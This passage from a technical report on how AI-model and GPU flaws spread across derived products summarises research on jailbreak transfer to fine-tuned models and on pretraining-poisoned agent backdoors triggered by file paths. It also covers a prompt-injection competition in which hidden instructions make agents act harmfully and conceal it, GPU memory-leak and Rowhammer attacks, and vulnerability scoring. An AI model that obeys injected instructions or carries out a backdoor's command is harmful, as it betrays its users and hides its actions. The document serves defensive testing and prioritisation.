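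A low transfer success rate can mean that derivatives rarely inherit the flaw, or that the attack was also weak against the parent model. Dividing the transfer success rate by the attack's success rate on the parent distinguishes these cases. The "carried over" columns below show the result, which is approximate because the parents' success rates come from a separate test.

| Parent | Standard attack: parent | Both | Carried over | New attack: parent | Both | Carried over |
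|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 24.4% | 54% | 87% | 69.6% | 80% |
| Llama 2 13B | 24% | 9.4% | 39% | 82% | 62.6% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 12.4% | 36% | 96% | 75.8% | 79% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43% | 17.2% | 40% | 100% | 89.0% | 89% |
| Qwen 7B | 48% | 17.8% | 37% | 92% | 71.0% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 30.0% | 56% | 100% | 86.2% | 86% |
| Gemma 7B | 64% | 24.4% | 38% | 100% | 67.2% | 67% |
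| Baichuan2 7B | 72% | 39.6% | 55% | 99% | 85.6% | 86% |

The 9.4% for Llama 2 13B is low because the standard attack worked on the parent only 24% of the time. About two in five of the prompts that worked on the parent also worked on its derivatives, much the same share as for DeepSeek or Gemma. With the new attack, at least two-thirds of the successful prompts carried over for every parent.

These percentages are shares of prompts, not of models. Even on the most resistant of the 40 derivatives, 58% of the new attack's prompts worked. An attacker needs only one working prompt, so anyone calculating reach should count all 40 as having the flaw (*c* = 1).

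Light training can also damage a model's safety training, which would make derivatives easy to jailbreak even if they inherited no flaw from their parents. Tan and colleagues checked for this by sending the harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. Both parents and derivatives refused nearly all of them.

Keeping its adapted weights private may not protect a company. In these tests, the attacker never saw the derivative's weights or queried it while preparing the prompts, yet the new attack did better on all eight families than the standard attack did with full access to the derivative. Another existing attack, AutoDAN, beat the new attack on four families when given full access. But the new attack used other derivatives of the same parent. Its transfer success rate on a Llama 2 7B derivative was 69% with four of these siblings and 59% with one. Derivatives of popular models are easy to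 find on Hugging Face, so needing them is unlikely to hold an attacker back for long.

The eight parents date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards. Tan and colleagues also tested two models with 70 billion parameters, whose derivatives had rates of 52% to 64%, but they adapted these only with LoRA. They acknowledge that the result might not hold for large models after full training. The experiments also do not cover a company that spends months retraining a model, although moderate changes in the length and strength of training made little difference on Llama 2 7B.

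### Quantisation, safety training and other defences

Many of the derivatives on Hugging Face are quantised copies, and quantisation did almost nothing to stop the new attack. Across the eight families, the transfer success rate was 62% to 83% for derivatives at ordinary precision, 62% to 86% at eight bits per number and 57% to 82% at four bits. LoRA derivatives, at 66% to 85%, were no safer than fully trained ones. Unless a test shows otherwise, it makes sense to assume that a quantised copy has its parent's flaws.

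Further safety training helped somewhat. Tan and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people would prefer, and the rate fell by 5 to 13 points, to between 54% and 76%. Each figure is based on 100 prompts, so the fall in any one family could be chance. But the rate fell in all eight families, which would happen only about once in 256 times if the training had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely.

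They also tried six existing defences. A filter that rejects unnatural-looking text stopped none of the prompts, because they read like ordinary language. Adding safety reminders or examples of refusals to each conversation lowered the rate by about 2 to 8 points in seven families and by about 20 in the Qwen2.5 family. The two strongest defences, which changed the model itself, still left rates of 47% to 72%. None of the six was a filter that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful, so the results don't show how well a product with such a filter would resist these prompts.

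The paper's own defence, PGP-Guard, cut the rate to between 16.4% and 33.8%. Before adapting a public model, the company secretly reorders and rescales some of the model's weights without changing any output. The derivative then develops from a different starting point than the one the attacker has studied. The defence depends on secrecy, because an attacker who obtained the protected weights could approximate the change. Guessing the change at random didn't help attackers much. Ten guesses for each of three parent models, at about 12 GPU-hours a guess, gave an average best rate of 29.9%.

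The defence seems to do little harm to quality. On derivatives of Llama 2 7B, it raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 28.3% to 29.3%, while the share of valid Python code fell from 83.1% to 80.0%. There is still reason to want independent confirmation of the protection, because the altered parent gives exactly the same outputs as the original. Every jailbreak therefore still works on it at first, and all the protection must come from later training taking a different course. Reordering alone shouldn't change that course, because ordinary training treats a model's units alike whatever their order, so the protection presumably comes mostly from the rescaling. The defence also doesn't protect existing derivatives unless their makers start again from an altered parent.

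### Ordinary errors and planted backdoors

A model adapted from another can inherit its ordinary mistakes as well as its vulnerability to attack. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, studied this from the point of view of insurers, who lose money when many customers have the same accident at once. They took eight image and eight text foundation models (general models that others adapt), adapted each to four classification tasks in its own medium, and measured how often the adapted models were wrong.

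Error rates on the four image tasks tended to rise and fall together as the foundation model changed. For example, derivatives of the two VGG models made fewer errors than derivatives of the two ResNet models on every task. For text, the pattern held for two financial sentiment tasks and one emotion task, but was weaker for sorting news articles by subject, which is less like the other three.

This supports the conclusion that a poor foundation model tends to make everything built on it worse, but it doesn't show that two derivatives fail on the same input. Two products could each be wrong 10% of the time and never fail on the same input, yet their error rates could still rise and fall together whenever their makers changed the foundation model. Each correlation also rests on only eight foundation models. For images, Li and colleagues trained only a small extra layer on top of each foundation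 model, which keeps as much of the original model as possible. Their result is a good reason to test derivatives for a shared exploit, but it can't predict whether those tests will find one.

A backdoor is a deliberately planted flaw. The model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, then does what the attacker intended. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor would survive the steps developers normally take to turn a raw model into a usable one. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then put each model through three stages of clean training to turn it into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer.

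The clean training barely affected the backdoor. In the largest model, which had four billion parameters, the agent issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 tries for 92.0% of test prompts after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name. The kind of trigger can evidently matter far more than the later training. When the trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to put where the agent would read it, the figure after the third stage was only 10.5%.

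With the file-path trigger, the final figure also rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. These results don't establish what would happen in models hundreds of times larger, but they don't support the hope that bigger models lose backdoors more easily.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability, and without the trigger they issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples. A maker who adapts such a model and checks only that it does its job would miss the backdoor and pass it on to customers.

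Other experiments found that later training can weaken a backdoor considerably. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted one that made a model reveal its hidden instructions when the input reached a certain length. They then trained the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The backdoor's success rate fell to about 40%, and the model sorted news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) briefly reviews earlier work, which also had mixed results. Some researchers have used clean training as a mild remedy, while others have found backdoors that survive it, including safety training. A supplier therefore can't declare a derivative clean just because someone has trained it further. Once the trigger is known, testing the derivative for it directly is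 far more informative.

### Models with different parents

Tan and colleagues found that jailbreaks usually transferred best to derivatives of the model they were developed on, but they also worked on unrelated models. Testing only a model's derivatives would therefore miss some of the spread. With the new attack, many pairings of unrelated models had transfer success rates above 60%. Rates varied considerably with the source model. Prompts developed on Llama 2 13B had an average rate of about 37% on other families, while those developed on Qwen 7B worked better on DeepSeek's derivatives than on Qwen's own.

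In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether models that process information in similar ways share weaknesses, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned they might. They compared 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, which gave 380 pairs counting both directions. To measure similarity, they found which of 10,000 harmless prompts each model represented as close neighbours, and rated two models as more similar the more neighbours they shared. They then sent each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts to every model ten times.

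In every pair of highly similar models, a jailbreak's strength on one was a good predictor of its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared jailbreaks, so a low similarity score doesn't mean a model is safe. The link between similarity and shared jailbreaks was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

A correlation like this could have some other cause, such as similar safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity directly, taking three pairs of models from different families and training one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers to harmless questions. The models' internal representations became more alike, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more likely to work on the model it had imitated. Developers often train models on the output of other models, and a family tree based on weights doesn't show this.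 If a supplier mentions such training, the tester has a reason to include the model that supplied the output.

These models are all fairly small and were tested in laboratory conditions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to attack 13 leading models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and models from the GPT-5 family. Competitors hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read during its work, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user.

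The 464 competitors made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers. But Dziemian and colleagues also published 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen and on none of the closed models. They chose these attacks because they hadn't transferred, so the 95 show that transfer can fail in many cases but not how often it does.

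The competition probably makes transfer look somewhat easier than it is, because competitors could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, and they knew more about each agent's task than a real attacker usually would. But jailbreaks also cross between companies outside the laboratory. CERT/CC issued a notice about two that affected many suppliers. When a serious exploit appears, the first round of tests should include a few models from unrelated families.

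### A test protocol

A supplier or coordinator who wants to know which products an exploit affects can proceed as follows:

1. Measure how often the exploit works on the parent model.
2. Group the products by parent and by safeguards, and take a sample from every group.
3. Test each sampled product whole, on a separate copy or with its supplier's permission.
4. Repeat the test many times, starting a new conversation each time.
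5. Run the same requests without the exploit, for comparison.
6. Report the number of trials as well as the number of successes.

Testers need to know how often an exploit works on the parent model to interpret results on its derivatives. If it works on the parent once in 50 tries, ten failures on a derivative don't show that the derivative is safe.

Grouping products prevents the common mistake of testing the five best-known ones and assuming that the rest are similar. Well-known products are likely to have better filters than obscure ones. For the shop's chatbot and others like it, a tester might group products by parent model (Llama 3 or another), whether they have a filter, and whether the model can use tools, which makes eight groups. Testers should test each very large product separately, because it can contribute more to reach than all the others in its group.

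A test of the whole product includes its instructions, filters and tools, and uses the settings that customers get. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a public competition of this kind, a three-week bug bounty that rewarded attacks on production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in real products. If the tester has the weights, the bare model is worth testing too. If the exploit works on the bare model but not in the product, the safeguards are blocking it, and the supplier should know that removing them would expose its customers.

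The tester also needs a strict definition of success. Angell and colleagues found that weak automated judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even when it contains nothing harmful, and so overstate transfer. When an exploit is meant to make an agent take an action, the tester can check the record of what the agent did. Dziemian and colleagues used programmed checks of this kind in 39 of their 41 scenarios.

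Repeating a test matters because a model can refuse a prompt nine times and comply the tenth. Angell and colleagues therefore recorded both the average score over ten answers, which shows how reliable an exploit is, and the worst of the ten, which shows whether it can work at all. Hu and colleagues counted an exploit as successful if it worked in any of 32 tries, since an agent in use may meet a trigger many times. Their 92.7% success rate would be possible even if a single try worked only about 8% of the time on average.

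Suppose a tester tries an exploit 60 times on one product and it never works. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60, which is 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. The tester can therefore rule out higher rates with 95% confidence, but a rate of about 5% remains possible. At 5%, an attacker with 50 independent tries would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of succeeding at least once, so 60 failures don't show that the product is safe from a patient attacker.

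| Trials without a success | Highest rate still plausible (95% bound) | Attacker's chance in 50 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | over 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 92% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates the middle column well enough for 60 or more trials. To be confident that an attacker with 50 tries has no more than a 5% chance of success, the tester needs about 2,900 trials without a success. That is feasible for an automated test of a chatbot, but much less so if someone has to reset an agent's files and accounts after each attempt.

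Low success rates do occur in practice. The most resistant model in the competition had a rate of 0.5%. At that rate, 60 trials would all fail 74% of the time, yet at least one of 50 independent tries would succeed 22% of the time.

The calculation assumes that tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is only roughly true. Repeating one prompt sixty times gives little evidence about how a slightly different prompt would perform, so the tester should include several variants. An attacker will find it harder to make 50 tries if the provider blocks an account after three suspicious requests, but may need fewer tries if they learn from each failure.

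The same arithmetic applies to a sample of products, but the result is a share of products rather than a success rate per try. If a group contains 2,000 small products and a random sample of 60 includes none that the exploit can break, up to about 5% of the group, or 100 products, could still be open to attack. Estimates of reach should use this share as the open share, *a*, in the formula, not the success rate per try, because a product that fails one time in 20 is fully open to anyone who can keep trying.

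## Checking which devices share a hardware flaw

Testers can check a sample of products to see how far a hardware flaw has spread, as they can for a flaw in an AI model, but they must first decide which devices to group together. A group of all devices with GPUs would be far too broad, since it would include phones, laptops and servers, and at least seven companies design GPUs. Even a GPU's model number can mislead, because a GPU product combines several components and shares each with a different set of other products.

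| Component | What it does | Which other products share it |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon (the GPU chip) | Does the calculations | Everything built on the same chip design. NVIDIA's RTX A4500, A5000 and A6000 cards all use one called GA102 |
| Memory chips | Hold the model and the data it is working on | Cards with the same memory chips, even if their GPUs differ |
| Firmware | Runs on the device itself and manages it | Usually related devices from the same maker |
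| Driver | Lets the operating system control the GPU | Often several generations of one maker's GPUs |
| Programming interface, such as Vulkan or OpenCL | Lets programs run their own code on the GPU | GPUs from many makers |

A flaw in a driver can affect products with different chips. A flaw in a memory chip may affect only some of the cards with the same model number, if the maker buys memory from more than one supplier.

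### LeftoverLocals in phones, laptops and graphics cards

A GPU usually runs many short programs in turn. Each one keeps its most-used data in local memory, a small, fast store inside the chip. On GPUs with the LeftoverLocals flaw (CVE-2023-4969), nothing reliably cleared this memory before the next program started, even if that program belonged to someone else. Any program that could use the GPU could read what the last one had left there, without special privileges.

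Tyler Sorensen of the security company Trail of Bits discovered the flaw in 2023. In the test described in Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024), one program filled the local memory with a recognisable value and a separate program looked for that value. Trail of Bits says it tested 11 devices from seven GPU makers. A paper version of the same account by Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), also titled *LeftoverLocals*, gives the same total but lists 14 devices, eight of which leaked.

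| GPU maker | Devices tested | Did they leak? | Position in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone 12 Pro, iPad Air (third generation), MacBook Air (M2) | All three | Fixes in some devices |
| AMD | Radeon RX 7900 XT, RX 6700 XT, Ryzen 7 5700G | All three | Still affected |
| Qualcomm | Two phones, with Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 and 835 chips | Both | Firmware fix for some devices |
| Imagination | One Motorola phone | No, but Google found the leak on other Imagination GPUs | Fix released to customers in December 2023 |
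| Arm | Three phones and tablets | No | Arm said its devices were not affected |
| NVIDIA | GeForce RTX 4070 | No | NVIDIA said its devices were not affected |
| Intel | One small desktop computer | No | No reply |

Finding no flaw in one device doesn't rule it out in the manufacturer's other devices, as the Imagination result shows. The NVIDIA and Intel results also come from one device each, though NVIDIA separately confirmed that its products didn't have the flaw. Trail of Bits suggests that NVIDIA may have dealt with the problem because earlier researchers had found similar leaks in its GPUs.

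Whether a device leaked could depend on the programming interface. AMD's RX 7900 XT leaked through both Vulkan and OpenCL, but web pages use GPUs through WebGPU, which clears local memory before a program can read it. When Trail of Bits tried the test through WebGPU, it found only zeros, even on devices that leaked through other interfaces. An attacker therefore had to get a program onto the victim's device. Without WebGPU's clearing, getting the victim to visit a website might have been enough.

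The RX 7900 XT leaked about 5.5 MB each time a program ran on it. The seven-billion-parameter language model in the demonstration had about 33 layers. If each layer leaked once, a single query would leak about 181 MB (33 × 5.5), the figure Trail of Bits reports.

The leaked data was enough to reconstruct another user's conversation with the model, apart from some missing, repeated and wrong words. The attacker could first use it to identify the victim's model, then download that model's public weights and use them with the small amount of data left by the last layer to work out the model's answer. The method would not work as shown on a model whose weights the attacker couldn't get.

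The researchers also made the demonstration easier by replacing one calculation in llama.cpp, the program that ran the model, with their own version. They say a more complicated attack would work without this change, but they didn't demonstrate one.

For LeftoverLocals, the open share, *a*, depended mostly on who else could use the GPU at the same time as the victim. Trail of Bits saw the leak on Linux servers with several users, even when each user's program ran in its own container, which is meant to keep programs apart. Large cloud companies seemed less likely to be affected, because they rarely let customers share a GPU without physically dividing it, but Trail of Bits couldn't confirm this.

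On phones, the researchers couldn't get a malicious app to read the memory from the background. The app had to be on the screen beside the victim's app, or the user had to switch quickly between the two. Phones made up a large part of *N*, but the share open to attack was probably much smaller for phones than for shared servers.

### How the makers repaired LeftoverLocals

Trail of Bits reported the flaw to CERT/CC on September 8, 2023, and CERT/CC contacted the GPU makers. The preliminary publication date was December 11, but some makers asked for more time, so Trail of Bits moved it to January 16, 2024, when many devices still had no fix.

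Apple didn't reply until January 13, when it confirmed that its A17 and M3 chips contained fixes but didn't say which older devices it had patched. In a test on January 10, the MacBook Air with an M2 chip still leaked, but the iPad Air with an A12, a chip several years older, no longer did. Owners therefore couldn't judge the risk from the age of their device.

Qualcomm put a fix for some devices into version 2.07 of its firmware. Phone owners still had to wait for their phone's manufacturer to send it, as with other Android updates. Imagination's fix, in version 23.3 of its driver kit, also went first to the companies that build products with its GPUs.

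AMD confirmed in January that its devices were still affected and that it was considering mitigations. It planned a mode that would protect only those who turned it on. One open-source Linux driver for AMD GPUs already cleared local memory, but as a separate step, so another program could run before it happened. Trail of Bits argues that the GPU has to finish a program and clear its memory as one uninterrupted operation.

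Google scheduled mitigations for AMD and Qualcomm GPUs in ChromeOS, its laptop operating system, for the day of publication. An AMD chip could therefore be protected in a Chromebook but not in a Linux computer, so anyone counting affected devices needed to know the operating system as well as the chip.

Software makers could protect their own products by making every GPU program clear its local memory before finishing. But many products get their GPU code from libraries inside other libraries, and the product makers may not know which parts of that code use local memory. The shop with the chatbot probably could not have made this change itself.

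These were the fixes as of early 2024. CERT/CC's notice on the flaw, last updated the day after publication, advises owners to consult their vendor and keep their devices up to date. Someone with an M2 MacBook or an AMD card can check for newer fixes by searching the vendor's later bulletins for CVE-2023-4969.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

New firmware or drivers could fix LeftoverLocals because the chip only needed to clear its memory at the right time. Rowhammer is a physical weakness of the memory chips, and software can at best make it harder to exploit. These chips store bits as small electric charges arranged in rows. Activating one row many times in quick succession can make charge leak from a nearby row until a bit there flips from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0. Researchers have known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

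Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to show Rowhammer on a separate graphics card. They searched four banks (sections of memory) on each of three NVIDIA GPUs. They found eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. They found none on a laptop RTX 3080, which also uses GDDR6, or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM2e memory.

The four banks searched make up about 1% of the A6000's memory, so at the same rate the whole card would have nearly 800 bit flips. But the search took 30 hours per bank, so covering the whole card would take more than a year, and nobody is likely to do that.

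A single bit flip can ruin a model if it hits the right bit. The researchers attacked five image-recognition models that stored their weights as 16-bit numbers. Changing one particular bit in such a number from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical small weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. Two of the four flips they tried hit this bit, and accuracy fell from 57–80% to about 0.1% or less. The other two hit less important bits and made almost no difference. None of the flips hit the equivalent bit of a 32-bit number, so models stored that way were not seriously damaged on this card.

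GPUHammer's attacker had to share the card with the victim. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) removed that condition in *GPUBreach*. They used bit flips to alter the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which memory each program may use. An ordinary program could then read and change everything in the GPU's memory. From there it exploited errors in NVIDIA's driver to take control of the whole computer. Even a workstation with one user is open to this attack if that user runs a malicious program.

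GPUBreach uses bit flips and driver errors, and the driver errors were much more widespread. The researchers produced real bit flips only on an A6000, so they showed the complete attack only on that GPU. The driver errors were in versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. The researchers tested the driver part of the attack with simulated flips on a laptop RTX 3080 and on an L4, a server GPU, and it worked on both. The driver would therefore not stop an attacker who could flip the right bits on those GPUs, but the researchers saw no real flips on either.

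### What a test on one card shows about others

The same research group later found a stronger attack, which added to the list of vulnerable cards. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) activated the rows nearest their target more intensively than earlier attacks had. They tested four NVIDIA cards with GDDR6 memory and found flips on all four. They also timed a complete takeover like GPUBreach's on each card, first with GPUHammer's way of causing flips and then with their own. These results are for cards with error correction turned off.

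| Card | Chip design | Flips per GB, new method | Takeover, GPUHammer's method | Takeover, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | GA102 | 114,488 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | GA102 | 377,552 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | GA102 | 75,024 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4000 | GA104 | 72,768 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |

GPUHammer's method took about seven minutes on the A5000 and almost 22 hours on the A6000. The A6000 was the hardest of these four cards to attack, yet it was the only card on which GPUHammer had found flips in 2025. GPUHammer hadn't tested the A5000, the easiest of the four, so an owner would have been badly wrong to take its absence from the results as a sign that it was safe.

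The A5000 had about five times as many bit flips per gigabyte as the A4500, though both have the same chip design and type of memory. The number of flips also varies with the individual memory chip and its temperature. Two cards of the same model may therefore not be equally easy to attack, and testing a few cards can't give a reliable rate for the rest.

GPUThor produced no flips on the tested GPUs that used HBM memory, a variant called GDDR6X, or GDDR6 in newer generations. That is some reason to put those cards lower on the list, but not to remove them. In the GPUHammer tests, the first memory access pattern produced no flips even on the A6000, and only a second pattern revealed the flaw. Some HBM memory also corrects single flips inside the chip, where a tester can't see them.

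The sampling calculation used for products that run a faulty AI model gives even less reassurance for hardware. If a tester picks one card at random and doesn't find the flaw, up to 95% of cards of the same type could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence.

NVIDIA's advice covered many more products than the published tests. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists seven families (Blackwell, Ada, Hopper, Ampere, Jetson, Turing and Volta) for which NVIDIA recommended error correction after GPUHammer. That recommendation doesn't mean that every card in those families is vulnerable. In the formula, *c* is 1 for the four models in the table and unknown for most of the rest, so an estimate of reach should give a low figure that counts only those four models and a high figure that also counts the models for which *c* is unknown.

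### What error-correcting memory protects and costs

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that the GPU uses to check the data. GPUThor infers that the A6000 stores one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. If one bit in such a group flips, the GPU corrects it. If two flip, the GPU can detect the error but not correct it. Three flips can look like a single one, and the GPU may then "correct" the wrong bit and continue with bad data.

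All eight of GPUHammer's bit flips were single-bit errors, which error-correcting code (ECC) would have corrected. ECC also stops the version of GPUBreach that its researchers demonstrated. ECC takes up 6.25% of the card's memory, or 3 GB of the A6000's 48 GB, which could leave too little room for a large model. In the GPUHammer tests, it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

These drawbacks help explain why many cards run without ECC. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. GPUThor used an A4000, an A4500 and an A5000 rented from a provider that didn't let customers turn it on. Those customers can't use the main protection NVIDIA recommends, so they have to ask the provider to enable it or move their work elsewhere.

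GPUThor showed that ECC isn't a complete defence. With ECC on, the A6000 detected but couldn't correct 94 errors in four banks. These errors came about once an hour, and each one stopped everything running on the GPU until someone reset it. The card also treated one triple flip as a correctable error. The researchers could still take over the computer, but finding suitable flips took four days, whereas the whole attack had taken about a minute with ECC off.

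The computer's IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory that a device can reach, provided further protection. The researchers took over the computer only by using the triple flip when the IOMMU was on, but some of the 94 detected errors were enough when it was off, as is common on Ubuntu Linux. This was because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after each detected error. It is therefore worth having both ECC and the IOMMU, even though this A6000 was still vulnerable with both.

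The long preparation also gives an administrator a chance to notice the attack. A sudden rise in corrected errors is a warning sign, though the researchers found that the card's error counter largely stops counting after a few thousand.

In August, OSG (2026), a group that pools computers for scientific research, summarised NVIDIA's updated advice, which is to use ECC together with the IOMMU. A driver update alone doesn't fully solve the problem. Like SGLang's flaw, GPUThor has no CVE number for a scanner to match. According to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026), the researchers plan to publish their code on November 15, and owners of the four cards would do well to check their settings before then.

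### A checklist for device owners

1. Identify the exact chip. "MacBook Air" isn't precise enough for LeftoverLocals, because Apple fixed the M3 while the M2 still leaked. Phones sold under similar names may have GPUs from different makers.

2. Find out the memory type and whether ECC is on. For Rowhammer, start with cards that have GDDR6. OSG's computers have included two such models, the A10 and the RTX 2080 Ti, which NVIDIA hasn't confirmed as vulnerable. Cards like these belong on the list as unknown until someone tests them.

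3. Record the driver, firmware and operating system versions and compare them with the vendor's bulletins. Search for the flaw's name as well as its CVE number. If the bulletin offers an optional protection, check that it is on.

4. Work out whether strangers can run code on the same GPU. They may be other customers of a cloud provider, colleagues on a shared server or the makers of apps on a phone. Flaws in other components count too. The shop may have a GPU to itself, but a malicious model that exploited the Transformers flaw could run an attacker's code on its server, and GPUBreach could then turn that foothold into control of the whole machine. If strangers can run code, turn on the IOMMU and keep sensitive work on a GPU that nobody else uses.

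5. Check that the device still receives updates. A firmware fix is no use to the owner of a phone whose manufacturer has stopped sending them. If no update is coming, the owner can remove apps they don't trust, stop using the device for private conversations with a model, or replace it.

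## Estimating the harm and deciding what to repair first

A supplier usually has several flaws to repair, and often the same few engineers must repair them all. To decide where to start, they need to know each flaw's severity (the harm it can do in one affected product) and its reach. A flaw that lets an attacker take over a server is severe even if only ten servers have it. A flaw that makes a chatbot insult its user does little harm in one conversation but could affect millions of conversations.

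The order of repair depends on severity, reach, how likely an attack is and how long each repair takes. An engineer who sorted by severity alone would always start with the ten servers, even though the insults have a wider reach. CERT/CC considered both severity and reach when it judged that two jailbreaks mattered more than their low severity suggested, because they affected so many suppliers.

### What a CVSS score includes

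Most published flaws have a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an American non-profit for security teams, maintains the system and published its current specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, in 2023. Suppliers usually publish only the base score, which combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage a successful attack does. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated high, and scores of 9.0 or more are rated critical.

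An attack over the internet gets a higher CVSS score than one that requires touching the device, on the assumption that more people could carry it out. The score doesn't reflect the number of possible victims. FIRST lists the number of customers affected among the factors outside the scope of CVSS.

Analysts must also assume that a product is set up the way the attack requires. A base score for the Ollama flaw would describe a server that accepts requests from strangers, although some Ollama servers don't. A base score leaves out two terms of the reach formula, the number of copies, *N*, and the share open to attack, *a*.

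Customers can adjust a flaw's CVSS base score for their own setup and for evidence of attacks. This helps a hospital rank the flaws in its own computers, but it doesn't give the maker of a shared library an estimate of the total harm across all its customers. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that a base score measures severity rather than risk, and that nobody should rely on it alone.

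### The same flaw in a chatbot and in an agent

Severity depends partly on a product's tools, so a model flaw that merely embarrasses the shop through its chatbot could expose private messages in an email agent. OWASP has drafted an extension of CVSS, called AIVSS, to account for this difference. The security company Spektion (2026) notes that it was still at version 0.8 in mid-2026. An assessor rates ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1, including whether it acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are and whether it keeps a memory between sessions. The ratings then raise the CVSS score part of the way towards 10:

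**AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F ÷ 10 × T) × M**

*F* is the sum of the ten ratings. *T* is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1 for a product with weak safeguards or none, and falls to 0.67 for one with strong, tested safeguards.

Suppose a flaw has a CVSS score of 5.0, a working exploit exists and there are no safeguards. In a simple chatbot whose ratings add up to 2, the flaw's score rises to 5 + 5 × 0.2 × 0.97, or about 6.0. In an email agent whose ratings add up to 6, it rises to about 7.9, which moves the flaw from medium to high severity.

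The formula allows for differences between products, but it is less precise than it looks. OWASP chose the 0.67 by consensus and calls it provisional. It also tells assessors to consider every system the agent can reach when they set the CVSS score, so they may count the same email access twice, in that score and again in the ten ratings.

OWASP gives the example of a flaw whose score rises from 2.1 to 7.1 because of what the agent can do, and recommends restricting the agent rather than concentrating on the patch. Restricting the agent is sensible if the patch will take weeks, and it also limits the damage from undiscovered flaws. But a complete patch stops that exploit whatever tools the agent has, so OWASP goes too far in claiming that patching alone would barely reduce the risk.

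To combine severity with reach, a supplier has to estimate the harm in real units, such as money lost or hours without service. Multiplying a severity score by the number of users doesn't work. OWASP cautions that the step from 5 to 6 in its scores doesn't represent the same amount of harm as the step from 9 to 10, so a flaw with a score of 8 isn't necessarily twice as harmful as one with a score of 4.

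### Evidence of attacks

The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, points out that a flaw with a severity score of 9.8 in obscure software can be less dangerous in practice than a 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using. CISA keeps an official list of flaws that attackers have used, and the security company VulnCheck keeps its own. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in that period. A supplier with hundreds of flaws to repair can therefore use such a list to find the few that most need attention.

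A flaw's absence from a list of exploited flaws is much weaker evidence than its presence. A flaw is listed only after someone notices an attack and reports it, which may be too late for many users. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list in 2025, and attackers had used 28.96% of them on or before the day the CVE record appeared, according to its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026).

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates which flaws attackers are likely to use, so it can help before any attack is known. Empirical Security, which helped create EPSS, announced the latest version for June 15, 2026, in *EPSS V5 Is Here* and claims a 23% improvement over the previous one.

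SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) produces a decision instead of a score. Users answer a tree of questions, such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, to reach an action, such as repairing it at once or waiting for the next scheduled update. Suppliers and customers use different trees because they have different decisions to make. OWASP is drafting a version for AI agents, for use alongside AIVSS.

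### 0DIN's score for jailbreaks

0DIN, which pays researchers for reports of flaws in AI models, includes a form of reach in its severity score. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives the formula:

**Score = 10 × (0.25 BV + 0.15 BM + 0.3 RT + 0.3 FD)**

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| BV, vendor blast radius | Share of model vendors whose models the jailbreak works on, out of at most 5 |
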